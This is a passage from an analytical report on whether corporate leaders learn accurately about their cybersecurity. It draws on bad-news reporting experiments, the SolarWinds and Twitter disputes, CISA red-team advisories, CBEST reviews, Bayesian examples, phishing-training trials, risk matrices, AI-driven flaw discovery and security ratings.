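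The students in Park's experiments were in their early twenties on average and didn't risk a job or a friendship by reporting the fault. They chose a number on a seven-point scale, which is easier than telling a manager in person. Real employees might be more fearful or take their duties more seriously. The experiments are good evidence that blame and a manager's reaction can affect what people report, but they did not follow a message through several layers, so we can't use them to replace the invented figure of four in five with a realistic one.

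### Why leaders overrule warnings

When bad news reaches decision-makers, they may still fail to hear it, ignore it or overrule it. Researchers call this the deaf effect. In *Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*, Cuellar asked 105 undergraduates to play a project leader who had just received a report of serious problems and had to decide whether to put the system into use or hold it for further testing. The experiment varied the credibility of the person reporting the problems and whether reporting them was part of that person's job.

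*The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, 2006), which appears to describe the same experiment, concludes that decision-makers are willing to change course if they consider the message relevant. Whether they considered it relevant depended mainly on the messenger's credibility and gender. Leaders can thus dismiss an accurate warning because of who delivers it, which makes it more serious when a summary leaves out the objector's name and expertise.

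*An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (Cuellar, 2009) combined three laboratory experiments with a case study. Decision-makers tended to treat bad news as irrelevant when they doubted the person who reported it and thought the risk of failure was low. An illusion of control and a highly political workplace made this more likely. *The role of a bad news reporter in information technology project escalation* (2014) adds that men perceived less risk than women in such situations and were more likely to disregard the bad news.

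The finding about perceived risk suggests how overconfidence could sustain itself. An executive who concludes from several quiet years that the company is safe will find a warning less relevant than a worried colleague would, and so will learn less from it. However, leaders who receive hundreds of warnings have to overrule many of them, and will sometimes be right to do so. Calling such a decision a mistake requires showing that the leader misjudged the likelihood or the harm, given the information available at the time.

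In 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described such a misjudgement in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (AA24-326A), which recounts a red-team test of about three months at an American critical-infrastructure organisation that had requested it. The testers sent tailored emails to 13 people. One recipient ran two malicious files, but a technical safeguard stopped the attack. The testers then found a web server running outdated software with a known flaw. The server also contained a web shell, a hidden program that lets an outsider run commands, which someone had left there after an earlier security exercise.

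They got in through the web shell. About two weeks later they had taken over a domain controller, a server that manages logins across the organisation, and could reach nearly any of its Windows machines. They also got into several sensitive business systems, but found no way into the equipment that ran the organisation's physical operations.

The organisation's security team had warned management about the outdated software, and management had accepted the risk. The team then invited outsiders to look for flaws through a formal programme, and one participant broke in through that software. The break-in helped the team win management's support for a web application firewall, which can block malicious requests to a website. But the team left the firewall in monitoring mode and did not adequately check whether it had dealt with the flaw. CISA concludes that the leaders had misjudged how likely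 someone was to exploit the flaw and how much harm could follow.

The leaders' first decision to accept the risk might have been defensible. CISA does not report how likely they thought an attack was or what a repair would have cost, and any accepted risk looks foolish once someone has exploited it. After the outsider broke in, nobody could reasonably have treated the attack as hypothetical. By then the leaders had accepted the need for a repair, but the repair failed. A manager who heard only that the firewall was in place would have wrongly believed the problem was fixed, even though the report was accurate.

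The test also showed how information can be lost before anyone writes a finding. Security software raised an alert about the malicious files that the employee ran, but nobody read it. The alert for new administrator accounts was switched off when the testers first created one. When they simulated ransomware on nine employees' computers, only two employees reported it. Those two reports were enough for staff to identify every affected machine, but if only one employee had been affected, the organisation might have learned nothing.

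CISA's advisory is the best evidence here that leaders overruled a warning about a real weakness, because testers later showed what an attacker could do by exploiting it. The advisory covers a single organisation that was willing to invite the testers in, so it cannot show how common such decisions are.

### SolarWinds and its internal messages

Two public disputes let us compare this account with events inside named companies. In its 2023 lawsuit against SolarWinds and the company's security chief, Timothy Brown, the SEC relied heavily on internal documents. In a 2018 presentation, an engineer had called the company's remote access setup "not very secure". Brown had written that the company's security left critical assets "in a very vulnerable state". Meanwhile, a statement on the company's website described sound password and access practices. The SEC alleged that Brown knew about the weaknesses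 but did not fix them, and at times did not raise them far enough within the company.

The SEC also alleged that staff had underrated the severity of two incidents in 2020, in which customers had noticed suspicious activity involving SolarWinds' software. As a result, the company's procedures did not send the incidents to the executives who decided what to disclose. If so, one low severity rating was enough to keep each incident from those executives, as in the invented example.

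In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He rejected the claim about the two incidents because the company had a system for reporting such incidents upwards, and mistakes in using it did not show that it was defective. He allowed the fraud claim over the website statement to continue because the SEC had plausibly alleged that the statement was misleading about passwords and access. At that stage a judge has to assume the alleged facts are true, so he did not find that SolarWinds or Brown had deceived anyone.

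The SEC moved to drop the case in 2025 without having proved the remaining claim. The internal documents show that staff frankly criticised the company's security, and that some of this criticism reached the security chief or came from him, but not that it failed to reach the directors. Security staff in well-run companies also harshly criticise their defences, because finding faults is their job and a frank presentation can help them win money for repairs. An outsider who reads only the worst messages cannot tell whether managers ignored them or acted on them.

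### What Twitter told its board

Peiter Zatko's allegations against Twitter concern what its executives told the board, whereas the SolarWinds case was mainly about what the company told the public. Zatko, a well-known hacker, was Twitter's head of security from November 2020 until the company dismissed him in January 2022. That July he filed a whistleblower complaint with the SEC and other American authorities, and the press published it in August.

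Zatko alleged that executives told him to give the board his early findings orally instead of in a detailed written report, and that they wanted him to present selected data that gave a false impression of progress. According to his complaint, material for a board committee in December 2021 stated that 92 per cent of employees' computers had security software, but omitted that the software had flagged about a third of the machines as insecure. He said that another chart showed a fall in the number of people with excessive access to Twitter's systems, but counted only the few hundred with the most powerful access, while the much larger group with broad access had grown slightly.

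Twitter's chief executive, Parag Agrawal, called the allegations a "false narrative" full of inaccuracies and lacking important context, and the company said it had dismissed Zatko for poor performance and ineffective leadership. Zatko had reasons to portray himself as the honest messenger, since he had lost his job and had been responsible for security during much of the period he criticised. The executives he accused had equally strong reasons to deny his allegations. Elon Musk cited the complaint when he tried to withdraw from his agreement to buy Twitter, but he completed the purchase in October 2022, before the allegations could be tested at trial.

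If Zatko is right, directors received accurate figures that left out what they most needed to know, over the objections of the executive who understood the subject best. If Twitter is right, he lost an ordinary argument about which figures to emphasise and later described it as deception. An investigator could check whether the figures were selective by comparing the December material with the data behind it, but would also have to ask the directors what else they had heard and what they believed when the meeting ended to learn whether the figures misled anyone.

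## Do attack tests and real breaches correct leaders' beliefs?

A realistic attack test can show leaders within weeks that their defences are weaker than they thought, which a year without a breach cannot do. It is less certain that leaders then change their minds, because published reports on such tests describe what testers did and staff noticed, but not what executives believed before and after. A real breach is harder to ignore, but it costs far more and often leaves a poorer record of what went wrong.

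### What a red team can observe

Suppose a company has software that raises an alert when an intruder takes over an employee's computer. An auditor checks that the company has installed the software and written a procedure for handling alerts. A vulnerability scanner looks for computers that lack security updates. A red team takes over a computer and sees whether anyone reads the alert, and whether that person has the authority to disconnect the computer and does so before the testers move on to another one.

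Red-team testers are also trying to break in, so if one method fails they try another, whereas an auditor works through a list that the company has usually seen in advance. Trying several methods partly answers Herley's objection that an attacker may use one the defenders never listed. The FedScoop commentary *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) argues that a completed assessment cannot establish whether today's defences and response procedures will work together. A red-team test can show this, but only for the attacks that the testers try.

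CISA (2023) tested an organisation that it described as having a "mature cyber posture". Extra login checks kept the testers out of one sensitive system, and they ran out of time to break into a second. But the staff detected nothing throughout the test, even when the testers tried to provoke a response. An executive there could have agreed with CISA that the organisation's security was mature and still been badly wrong about whether anyone would notice an intruder.

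### The same attack on two organisations

In August 2026 CISA published advisory AA26-237A, "A Tale of Two SOCs" (security operations centres), about two tests it ran at the same time with similar methods. One organisation provided government services and the other was a water utility. Both had asked for the test, and CISA names neither.

At the government organisation, the testers took over several workstations, then the whole network, then sensitive business systems and cloud accounts. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that they read the security team's email to find out whether anyone had noticed. Security software raised low- and medium-rated alerts about the intrusion, but thousands of false alarms hid them. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) adds that staff examined some of the genuine alerts, could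 not work out who owned the system, and dismissed them as false. The organisation had several security teams that could not see one another's alerts, and no written procedure for escalating a problem. It learned of the intrusion from CISA afterwards.

At the water utility, three employees clicked on a malicious link, and the security team isolated their computers in 2, 10 and 20 minutes. To continue the test, a few staff who knew about it gave the testers a computer with the access they would have had if nobody had noticed the attack. From there, the testers took control of the network and could read every employee's email. The security team caught them again when they reached a computer on the edge of the network that runs the utility's physical equipment.

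CISA fully compromised both organisations, but that result is easy to misread. According to Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (2026), CISA took over the utility's network using access that the utility's own staff had supplied. The utility's directors had good reason to believe that their staff would catch an intruder who arrived by email, but equally good reason to doubt that the company could contain one who got past them. A single verdict of "passed" or "failed" would have hidden either that strength or that weakness.

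WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), a summary from the water industry's security information service, says the utility did well because its staff knew what normal activity looked like and could act fast, "not because of a bigger budget". That fits CISA's account, but WaterISAC gives neither organisation's budget, and the two organisations differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. Alerting software alone was not enough, because the government organisation had it too.

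The two organisations had the same weakness in their cloud systems. Neither used a Microsoft safeguard that limits what programs, as opposed to people, can access, and CISA said its red team had never seen an organisation use it. Directors who compared their company with its peers, even accurately, would therefore not have learned that lacking the safeguard was a weakness.

### Five months inside a federal agency

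CISA can test US federal agencies without their permission or advance notice. In 2023 it spent about eight months testing a large, unnamed agency. For the first five months its testers imitated hackers working for a foreign state, and for the last three they helped the agency's staff improve their defences. A few people at the agency knew about the test, but the security team did not.

The testers got in through a web server that had not received an available security update, and separately by deceiving an employee. They took over the agency's main network and reached its most critical systems, then moved into the network of another organisation that the agency trusted. CISA says ordinary audits and assessments rarely examine such routes between organisations, partly because different bodies own the networks. When CISA told the agency's security team about the intrusion after five months,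 the team did not appear to be investigating it.

Some of the agency's defences had worked. Security software caught and isolated several of the testers' tools, but staff did not always review its alerts daily. System administrators investigated odd network behaviour for weeks without the security team knowing. The defenders also left one kind of network traffic unmonitored because they believed their parent organisation was monitoring it. A director who asked whether anyone had seen anything suspicious should have been told "yes", but nobody had connected the signs.

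The agency had also tested itself before, and its defenders were used to catching an internal red team that relied on particular techniques. CISA's testers used different ones. A record of catching the internal team would have been genuine but misleading evidence of good security. The Bank of England (2025) urges financial companies to change testers between assessments, and says regulators will ask companies that don't to explain why.

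CISA promptly told its contacts at the agency about the problem with the web server, yet the agency took over two weeks to install the update and did not investigate the affected servers thoroughly. The agency's incident report described the first break-in but not how far the testers had spread, and it left out the administrators' investigation. An executive who read only that report would have thought the incident much smaller than it was.

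The agency did more once the testers worked with its staff. It removed over 30 per cent of its service accounts (accounts used by programs, not people) and rebuilt groups of servers from scratch. It also responded faster to known attack techniques. The three months of joint work may have mattered as much as the break-in, because the staff had to find the evidence themselves instead of receiving a list of faults.

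### How far one result should move a leader

The chief executive in the earlier calculation, who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the company's defences were strong, could raise that figure only to 54 per cent after a quiet year. Suppose she commissions a red-team test instead. As an illustration, assume that staff with strong defences detect the testers 70 per cent of the time and staff with weak ones 20 per cent. If they miss the testers, the chance that the defences are strong falls to:

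0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.80) = 27%

If they detect the testers, it rises to:

0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.20) = 78%

Either result is stronger evidence than five quiet years, which would have raised her estimate of the chance that the defences are strong to 70 per cent. One test is still not conclusive, because on these figures even strong defences miss the testers three times in ten. A CISO who blames a single failure on bad luck may therefore be right. But after two failures in a row, with no repairs in between, the chance that the defences are strong is only 12 per cent.

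A leader who starts out overconfident needs more evidence to change her mind. If she is 90 per cent sure that the defences are strong, one failed test should lower her confidence only to 77 per cent, and a second to 56 per cent. Even if she reasons perfectly from the results, she can still be too confident after two failures, because her initial confidence exceeded her evidence. A board that tests its defences once every few years may never correct such a belief.

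Real leaders may react more or less strongly than this. In the organisation that CISA described in 2024, managers had accepted a risk but backed a new safeguard after an invited outsider exploited that risk. A demonstration can therefore persuade people when a written warning has not. This is one case, and CISA did not ask the managers how their estimates had changed.

### Recurring weaknesses at British financial companies

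Britain's financial regulators run a scheme called CBEST, in which accredited testers attack the live systems of major banks, insurers, investment managers and the companies that run markets and payments. Specialists first work out which attackers are likely to target each company, and the testers imitate them. The Bank of England's 2025 review covers 13 assessments and can be compared with its 2024 and 2023 reviews.

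| Area | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Left in easily accessible internal stores | Weak, or stored in plain text | Weak, or stored in plain text |
| Account permissions | Broader than necessary | Too broad, including for administrators | Too broad, including for administrators |
| Internal networks | Too few barriers between systems | Too few barriers between systems | Too few barriers between systems |
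| Monitoring | Too few records of activity | Poorly tuned alerts, data theft missed | Poorly tuned alerts, data theft missed |

The reviews also describe good practice, including specialists at some companies in 2023 who removed the testers before they could affect important services. In 2025 the regulators counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment, but without the number of failed tactics, this count does not show how well the companies defended themselves.

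The recurring weaknesses suggest that companies do not always fix the problems they know about. The regulators publish each review so that the sector can learn from it, and a bank that read the 2023 edition knew what testers were likely to look for in 2025. But each review covers only the companies tested in that cycle. The companies that failed in 2023 may have fixed everything, and different companies may have failed in 2025 because they had not read the review or did not think it applied to them. Large companies also have so many accounts that a skilled tester will probably find a weak password somewhere, however much the company has improved.

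The regulators could distinguish between these explanations by publishing the share of companies' CBEST findings that were still open at their next test. If most had been closed, that would mean companies learn from their own tests but not from other companies'.

In the 2025 review, the regulators warn that quick fixes often leave the underlying cause in place. They advise companies to check that an installed repair has reduced the risk. Many companies skip this check, judging by the Horizon3.ai survey of CISOs.

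Companies in CBEST also rate their own threat intelligence, meaning how well they collect and use information about likely attackers. In 2025 their scores beat their targets in every area, even though testers were exploiting basic weaknesses at the same companies. The scores may still be accurate, because a company can know a great deal about its attackers and still have poor passwords. But the companies rated their day-to-day intelligence work as their strongest area, whereas in 2023 and 2024 it had been among the weakest. Either companies improved quickly or a different group of companies rated itself more generously, and the averages cannot show which.

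### Whether breaches teach more

On the earlier illustrative figures, a breach in the first year lowers the chance that the defences are strong from 50 to 20 per cent. A test attack that the defences miss lowers it to 27 per cent. The chief executive therefore learns almost as much from the test, and she can choose when to hold it and stop it before it does any damage.

A breach is harder to explain away than a successful attack test. Executives can say that the testers were unusually skilled or had inside help, but once customer records have been stolen, they can't call the harm hypothetical. A breach may also lead to a shareholder lawsuit, which seemed to make the overconfident chief executives in Banerjee and colleagues' study more cautious.

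Boards can also infer too much from a breach. If 20 per cent of companies breached in their first year had strong defences, and every breached company's board dismissed its CISO, one in five of those dismissed would have done the job well. Higher spending after a breach doesn't prove that a board has learned from it, since a new product can reassure directors without making the company safer.

Leaders also learn little from breaches because the evidence disappears. CISA's testers deliberately left traces in the federal agency's records, but the agency still had to combine records from all its systems to understand what had happened. It kept some of those records for only 60 to 90 days. If an organisation with the same policy took 181 days to find an intruder, the average IBM reports, it would already have deleted the records of how the intruder got in. It might then repair the last thing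 the intruder touched rather than the weakness that let them in.

Leaders seem to learn even less from other organisations' disasters. The 2017 WannaCry attack spread malicious software around the world through a Windows flaw for which an update was already available. Nine years later, some organisations had still not dealt with familiar problems. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in attacks that used AI, and said that none of the weaknesses being exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). But the NCSC hears mainly about attacks that succeed, so its evidence largely leaves out organisations that learned the lesson.

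### When a test reassures too much

CISA's tests of critical-infrastructure organisations are voluntary. Organisations that ask for one may be unusually careful or worried, and those most convinced that they are secure may see no reason to ask. Starks calls CISA's public reports on its red team rare, and CISA presumably writes about the tests that others can learn from. These cases are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often organisations in general would miss an intruder. The federal agency that CISA tested is a partial exception because it did not volunteer, but CISA chose to publish that case too.

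A test also checks only some of a leader's beliefs about security. Testers have limited time, and a company may forbid them to touch its most fragile systems, which are often the ones that most need testing. Testers normally stop before causing damage, so the test does not show whether the company could recover from an attack.

Staff who know a test is under way will read their alerts more carefully. Suppose a warning raises the detection rate to 90 per cent with strong defences and 60 per cent with weak ones. Detecting the testers then raises the chance that the defences are strong from 50 per cent to only 60 per cent, instead of the 78 per cent it would reach without a warning. Missing them would be stronger evidence of weak defences than usual, because the staff were looking for an attack.

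Managers can also soften the result before directors see it. If they present half of all missed tests as successes, a board that hears of a success should put the chance of strong defences at 59 per cent:

0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 0.60) = 59%

The 0.85 is the 70 per cent of tests that strong defences detect plus half of the 30 per cent they miss. The same sum for weak defences gives 0.60. A board that does not know about the softening will put the chance that its defences are strong at 78 per cent. Most of what the company paid to learn is then lost between the testers and the boardroom, although the test was sound.

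### What AI changes

Human testers are slow and scarce. CISA's work at the federal agency took eight months. *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA ended six of its free services because of concerns about workload. If AI models can do much of this work, organisations could test themselves far more often.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced AI, has shown how fast the cost is falling. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attacks on AISI's hardest simulated company network, which its designers built with no deliberate way in. Two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), that model succeeded in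 all 12 of its attempts, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

Twelve successes in twelve attempts would be unlikely if the model's true success rate on that network were below about 78 per cent. But AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public version, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test measured whether the network could keep an attacker out. Because nobody was defending the network, it could not measure whether staff would notice an attacker, so the water utility's main strength would not have counted.

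The $168 covers only the computing for the test. A company would also need access to a model without the usual safeguards, people to keep the model within agreed limits on live systems, and engineers to check and repair what it found. But the computing for one such attack a week would cost only about $8,700 a year, so a company could test each important repair and repeat any test whose result might have been luck.

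Cheap tests also go out of date quickly. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke into AISI's network. If a company with the same defences had used Sol as its tester, it would have recorded no breaches, but the newer models would have broken in even if the company had changed nothing. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for all organisations, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the NCSC wants them to reassess their resilience now. A board that is reassured by last year's test should ask which attackers it imitated.

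Criminals benefit from the same fall in costs. The NCSC says they already use AI attack software designed for red teams, often with cheap models that anyone can download. More frequent tests will help only organisations that can fix the flaws they reveal. The agency CISA tested took more than two weeks to install an available update, so under weekly testing it would have failed the next two tests for the same reason as the first.

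## Which numbers inform a board and which mislead it?

Boards test their defences only occasionally, but many receive figures about them every quarter. Some figures measure activity, such as how many updates engineers installed or how many employees completed their training. Others measure coverage, meaning the share of systems that have a control. Outcome measures show what happened when someone used the defences, such as how long staff took to notice a tester or how many attempts to restore a backup succeeded.

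| Type | Example | What the board still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Engineers installed 12,000 updates | How many updates are still missing |
| Coverage | 95% of accounts have a strong login check | Whether the list of accounts is complete |
| Outcome | Staff noticed the testers after six hours | Whether they would notice a different attack |

Activity measures encourage overconfidence because they look good whether or not the defences work. Suppose that 95 per cent of companies with strong defences and 90 per cent of those with weak ones can report that every employee completed security training. A chief executive who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the company's defences were strong should raise that estimate to only 51 per cent after seeing such a report. Most people would find the report more reassuring than that. Activity also rises when managers work harder,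 so directors see steady progress even if the company is as easy to break into as before.

Outcome measures are more informative, but companies usually have few of them. If nine out of ten test restores succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to almost 100 per cent. Averages can also hide failures. Suppose staff notice testers after one, two and three hours in three tests and never notice them in two others. The average detection time is two hours, because it leaves out the two tests in which staff noticed nothing.

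### The accounts nobody listed

A coverage figure can be badly wrong even if everyone counts correctly. Suppose a company knows of 10,000 accounts, and 9,500 of them have a strong login check. It also has 2,000 accounts that nobody listed, left behind by old software and former contractors, and none of them has the check. Managers report the first of these figures, but the second is the true one:

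9,500 ÷ 10,000 = 95%

9,500 ÷ (10,000 + 2,000) = 79%

Directors would think 500 accounts are unprotected, when the real number is 2,500. Unlisted systems are also likely to be the worst protected, because engineers cannot repair systems they do not know about.

An auditor can estimate how much is missing by comparing the company's list with an independent one. Suppose she picks 300 accounts at random from the login records and finds only 250 of them on the company's list. If the list is equally incomplete elsewhere, the total is about:

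10,000 ÷ (250 ÷ 300) = 12,000

Accounts that nobody uses do not appear in login records, and the company may have lost track of even more of those.

When staff find the missing accounts, reported coverage falls from 95 to 79 per cent, although the company is no less secure than it was the day before. If the board treats the fall as a failure, staff have a reason to stop looking for more.

### Phishing training and click rates

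Many companies send their own staff fake phishing emails and report how many people click. The click rate depends heavily on which email the company sends, even though it looks like an outcome measure.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed the 2023 trial at UC San Diego Health described earlier. The hospital system randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups of about 3,950 people and sent everyone one fake phishing email a month. In four groups, anyone who clicked saw training material, which was either general or about the specific email, and either a static page or an interactive exercise. In the control group, they saw only an error page.

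On average across the ten emails in the trial, about 13.8 per cent of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0 per cent of the trained groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points when calculated from the unrounded figures. An attacker who emailed 1,000 trained employees would get about 120 clicks instead of 138.

The choice of email made a much larger difference. 1.8 per cent of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, but 30.8 per cent clicked on one about vacation policy. A manager who sent the vacation email in January and the password email in December could report that clicks had fallen by 94 per cent, even if nobody had learned anything. Directors can't interpret a falling click rate unless the company uses equally difficult emails or keeps an untrained group for comparison.

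A monthly click rate also understates what a patient attacker could achieve. In the first month 9.7 per cent of employees clicked, but by the eighth month 56 per cent had clicked at least once.

Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees formally completed fewer than a quarter. Those who completed interactive training were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish it may be more careful anyway.

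*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) found that training had no significant effect among 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company, even though it was mandatory and came before the fake email. But the control group had only 462 people. If about 10 per cent of them clicked, the margin of error was nearly three percentage points, so the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in San Diego. Difficulty had a clearer effect, with click rates of 7 per cent for easy emails and 15 per cent for hard ones.

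Phishing training might even do harm. In the 15-month experiment in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), 801 people who were offered training after a click fell for two or more emails, compared with 647 who were not offered it, possibly because the training page made employees think the company had protected them from a real attack.

Completion rates, the usual measure of training, don't show whether employees learned anything. For *How to Design a Better Cybersecurity Readiness Program*, Abhari, Safaei Pour and Shirazi (2024) interviewed 23 employees of the four major American accounting firms. One said it was "very easy to get by without watching the content", and some employees used generative AI to answer the quizzes. Modi and colleagues likewise warn that high attendance and completion do not guarantee that training succeeds.

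How soon someone reports a suspicious email may be a more useful measure, because security staff can then block it for everyone else. Rozema and Davis compared groups of employees who received the same fake email. In 36 to 55 per cent of these groups, depending on the type of training, someone reported the email before anyone else clicked on it.

### Colours on a risk matrix

Boards often see risks rated red, amber or green. The colours usually come from a risk matrix, a table that gives a rating to each combination of likelihood and severity. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps fewer than one in ten. Such a matrix can also rank the smaller of two risks above the larger.

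Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats one of Cox's examples, which uses a matrix from an American military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour. Another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks are frequent, but the matrix treats an ounce as negligible and rates the first risk "medium", while the second is "high". In a week the first machine leaks:

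1 × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds

The machine with the lower rating therefore leaks more than five times as much. The ranking is wrong only if the harm depends on the total amount of fuel leaked. If a single large spill could start a fire, the matrix might be right.

Cox also showed that a matrix can be worse than random when severe events are rare and minor ones common, which is a familiar pattern in security. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and for every risk the two add up to 0.75. The matrix rates a risk "medium" if either number is above 0.5 and "low" if neither is. A risk with severity 0.7 and likelihood 0.05 is medium, and one with severity 0.4 and likelihood 0.35 is low. Multiplying the two numbers gives the size of each risk:

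0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035

0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14

The risk rated "low" is four times as large as the one rated "medium". In this example, every medium risk is smaller than every low one, so directors who followed the ratings would do worse than if they chose at random.

A matrix may rank real risks better than Cox's argument suggests. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tried a matrix on twelve infections that can spread through blood transfusions. The more severe infections were much rarer, as Cox's argument requires, but the matrix still correctly ranked the medium risks above the low ones. The researchers found reversals only when they added hypothetical infections. They concluded that matrices can inform decisions but should not drive them. Among the real infections, though, the largest "low" risk was about a thousand times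 the smallest.

A CISO could instead give the board the estimates behind the colour, such as a 10 to 20 per cent chance this year of losing the payroll system for more than three days, at a cost of $2 million to $5 million. Krisper prefers such ranges. They may still be guesses, and some of the CISOs whom Da Silva and Jensen interviewed thought that certain risks were impossible to measure. But a range at least shows directors how unsure the CISO is, and experience can contradict it, which is hardly possible with "amber".

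### Finding flaws and fixing them

Directors may also see a count of known software flaws that the company has not fixed. Attackers will probably never exploit most of them. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) identified 495 flaws that attackers were first seen exploiting in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4 per cent of the number published in that period. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells data that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first.

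A company can't ignore the other 98.6 per cent of flaws. Attackers may exploit some of them later, or may already be exploiting them unnoticed. Attackers also favour widely used software, so the proportion of dangerous flaws may be higher in an ordinary company's software than it is overall.

The percentage also falls when researchers publish more flaws but attackers exploit the same number. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 the number of published flaws was running more than 46 per cent above specialists' forecast, because of AI-assisted discovery and changes in reporting. A company's own count of flaws could rise for the same reasons without any change in its defences.

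A board learns more from how long the flaws that attackers already use stay open than from how many flaws have been fixed. Suppose a company has 10,000 unfixed flaws and attackers are using 140 of them. One team fixes 9,000 flaws but leaves 100 of those 140 open. Another team, given the same flaws, fixes only 500 but leaves five of the 140 open. A board that counts repairs would praise the first team, although it left open twenty times as many of the flaws that attackers are using.

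Finding flaws can also outpace fixing them. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also keeps a public ledger and reports flaws to maintainers, the volunteers and others who look after open-source software, whose code anyone can use. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, reviews the ledger as it stood on 2 November. The figure for flaws reported to maintainers comes from *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), which covers that review.

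| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings | 37,966 |
| Made public in the ledger | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

The 217 fixes are 0.6 per cent of all findings, 3 per cent of those in the ledger, and 4 per cent of the flaws that maintainers had either fixed or been told about. The last percentage is the fairest to maintainers, because they can't fix a flaw that nobody has reported to them.

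Even 4 per cent is probably too low, because the ledger seems to miss many repairs. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an earlier VulnCheck review, found 202 fixes in the ledger but 421 on Anthropic's own dashboard. By 30 November Anthropic had counted 629 confirmed repairs among 5,087 flaws in open-source projects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That is about 12 per cent, three times the ledger's rate, but about seven in eight flaws still had no confirmed repair.

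In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) checked VulnCheck's review against Anthropic's dashboard and found that only part of the criticism is justified. The ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Anthropic reported in May that a recent Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

The severity of a finding is uncertain too. Garrity found that, of the flaws rated by both Anthropic's model Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Maintainers know their software better, but they may also prefer a lower rating because it gives them more time. A board that hears only how many critical flaws its new AI tool has found should ask who rated them, how many have been fixed, and how many of those fixes have been retested.

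### What outsiders can measure

Security-rating companies scan the systems that an organisation exposes to the internet and give the organisation a score, much as a credit agency would. They look for problems such as outdated software and infected machines that send spam. They can't see whether the backups work or whether staff read security alerts.

Independent research suggests that such signs help predict incidents. In a 2015 study from the University of Michigan and other institutions, Yang Liu and colleagues used 258 external measurements of organisations' networks and more than 1,000 publicly reported incidents. Their model flagged 90 per cent of the organisations that had incidents and 10 per cent of those that did not.

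This is less decisive than it sounds, because most organisations have no reported incident in a given year. If 5 per cent have one, the model would flag 4.5 of them in every 100 organisations, along with 9.5 that had no incident. The chance of an incident at a flagged organisation would be:

4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 9.5) = 32%

One in three flagged organisations would have a reported incident. That is more than six times the average, so directors should take such a warning seriously, but most flagged organisations would have no reported incident. The model was trained on incidents that became public, so it may be worse at predicting those that victims kept quiet.

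Rating companies make stronger claims for their own products. SecurityScorecard has advertised that companies with its worst grade are 7.7 times as likely to suffer a breach as those with its best. Even if that figure is right, a board also needs to know how common breaches are. If 1 per cent of the best-rated companies suffered a breach each year, more than 92 per cent of the worst-rated would still avoid one.

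Insurers have better data on losses because customers have to report an incident to claim for it. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' answers to security questionnaires with their claims. Clients that used secure settings throughout their systems were more than five times less likely to have an incident. Clients that used the extra login check were only about 1.4 times less likely to have one, and the broker said the check works well only if it covers all remote and administrator access. As with the unlisted accounts, a company can truthfully answer that it uses the check while leaving some of that access uncovered.

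However, companies fill in the questionnaires themselves, so their answers have the same weaknesses as defence contractors' SPRS scores. The insurer Coalition avoids this problem by scanning customers' systems itself. It reported that businesses with a certain Cisco security device exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim in 2023.

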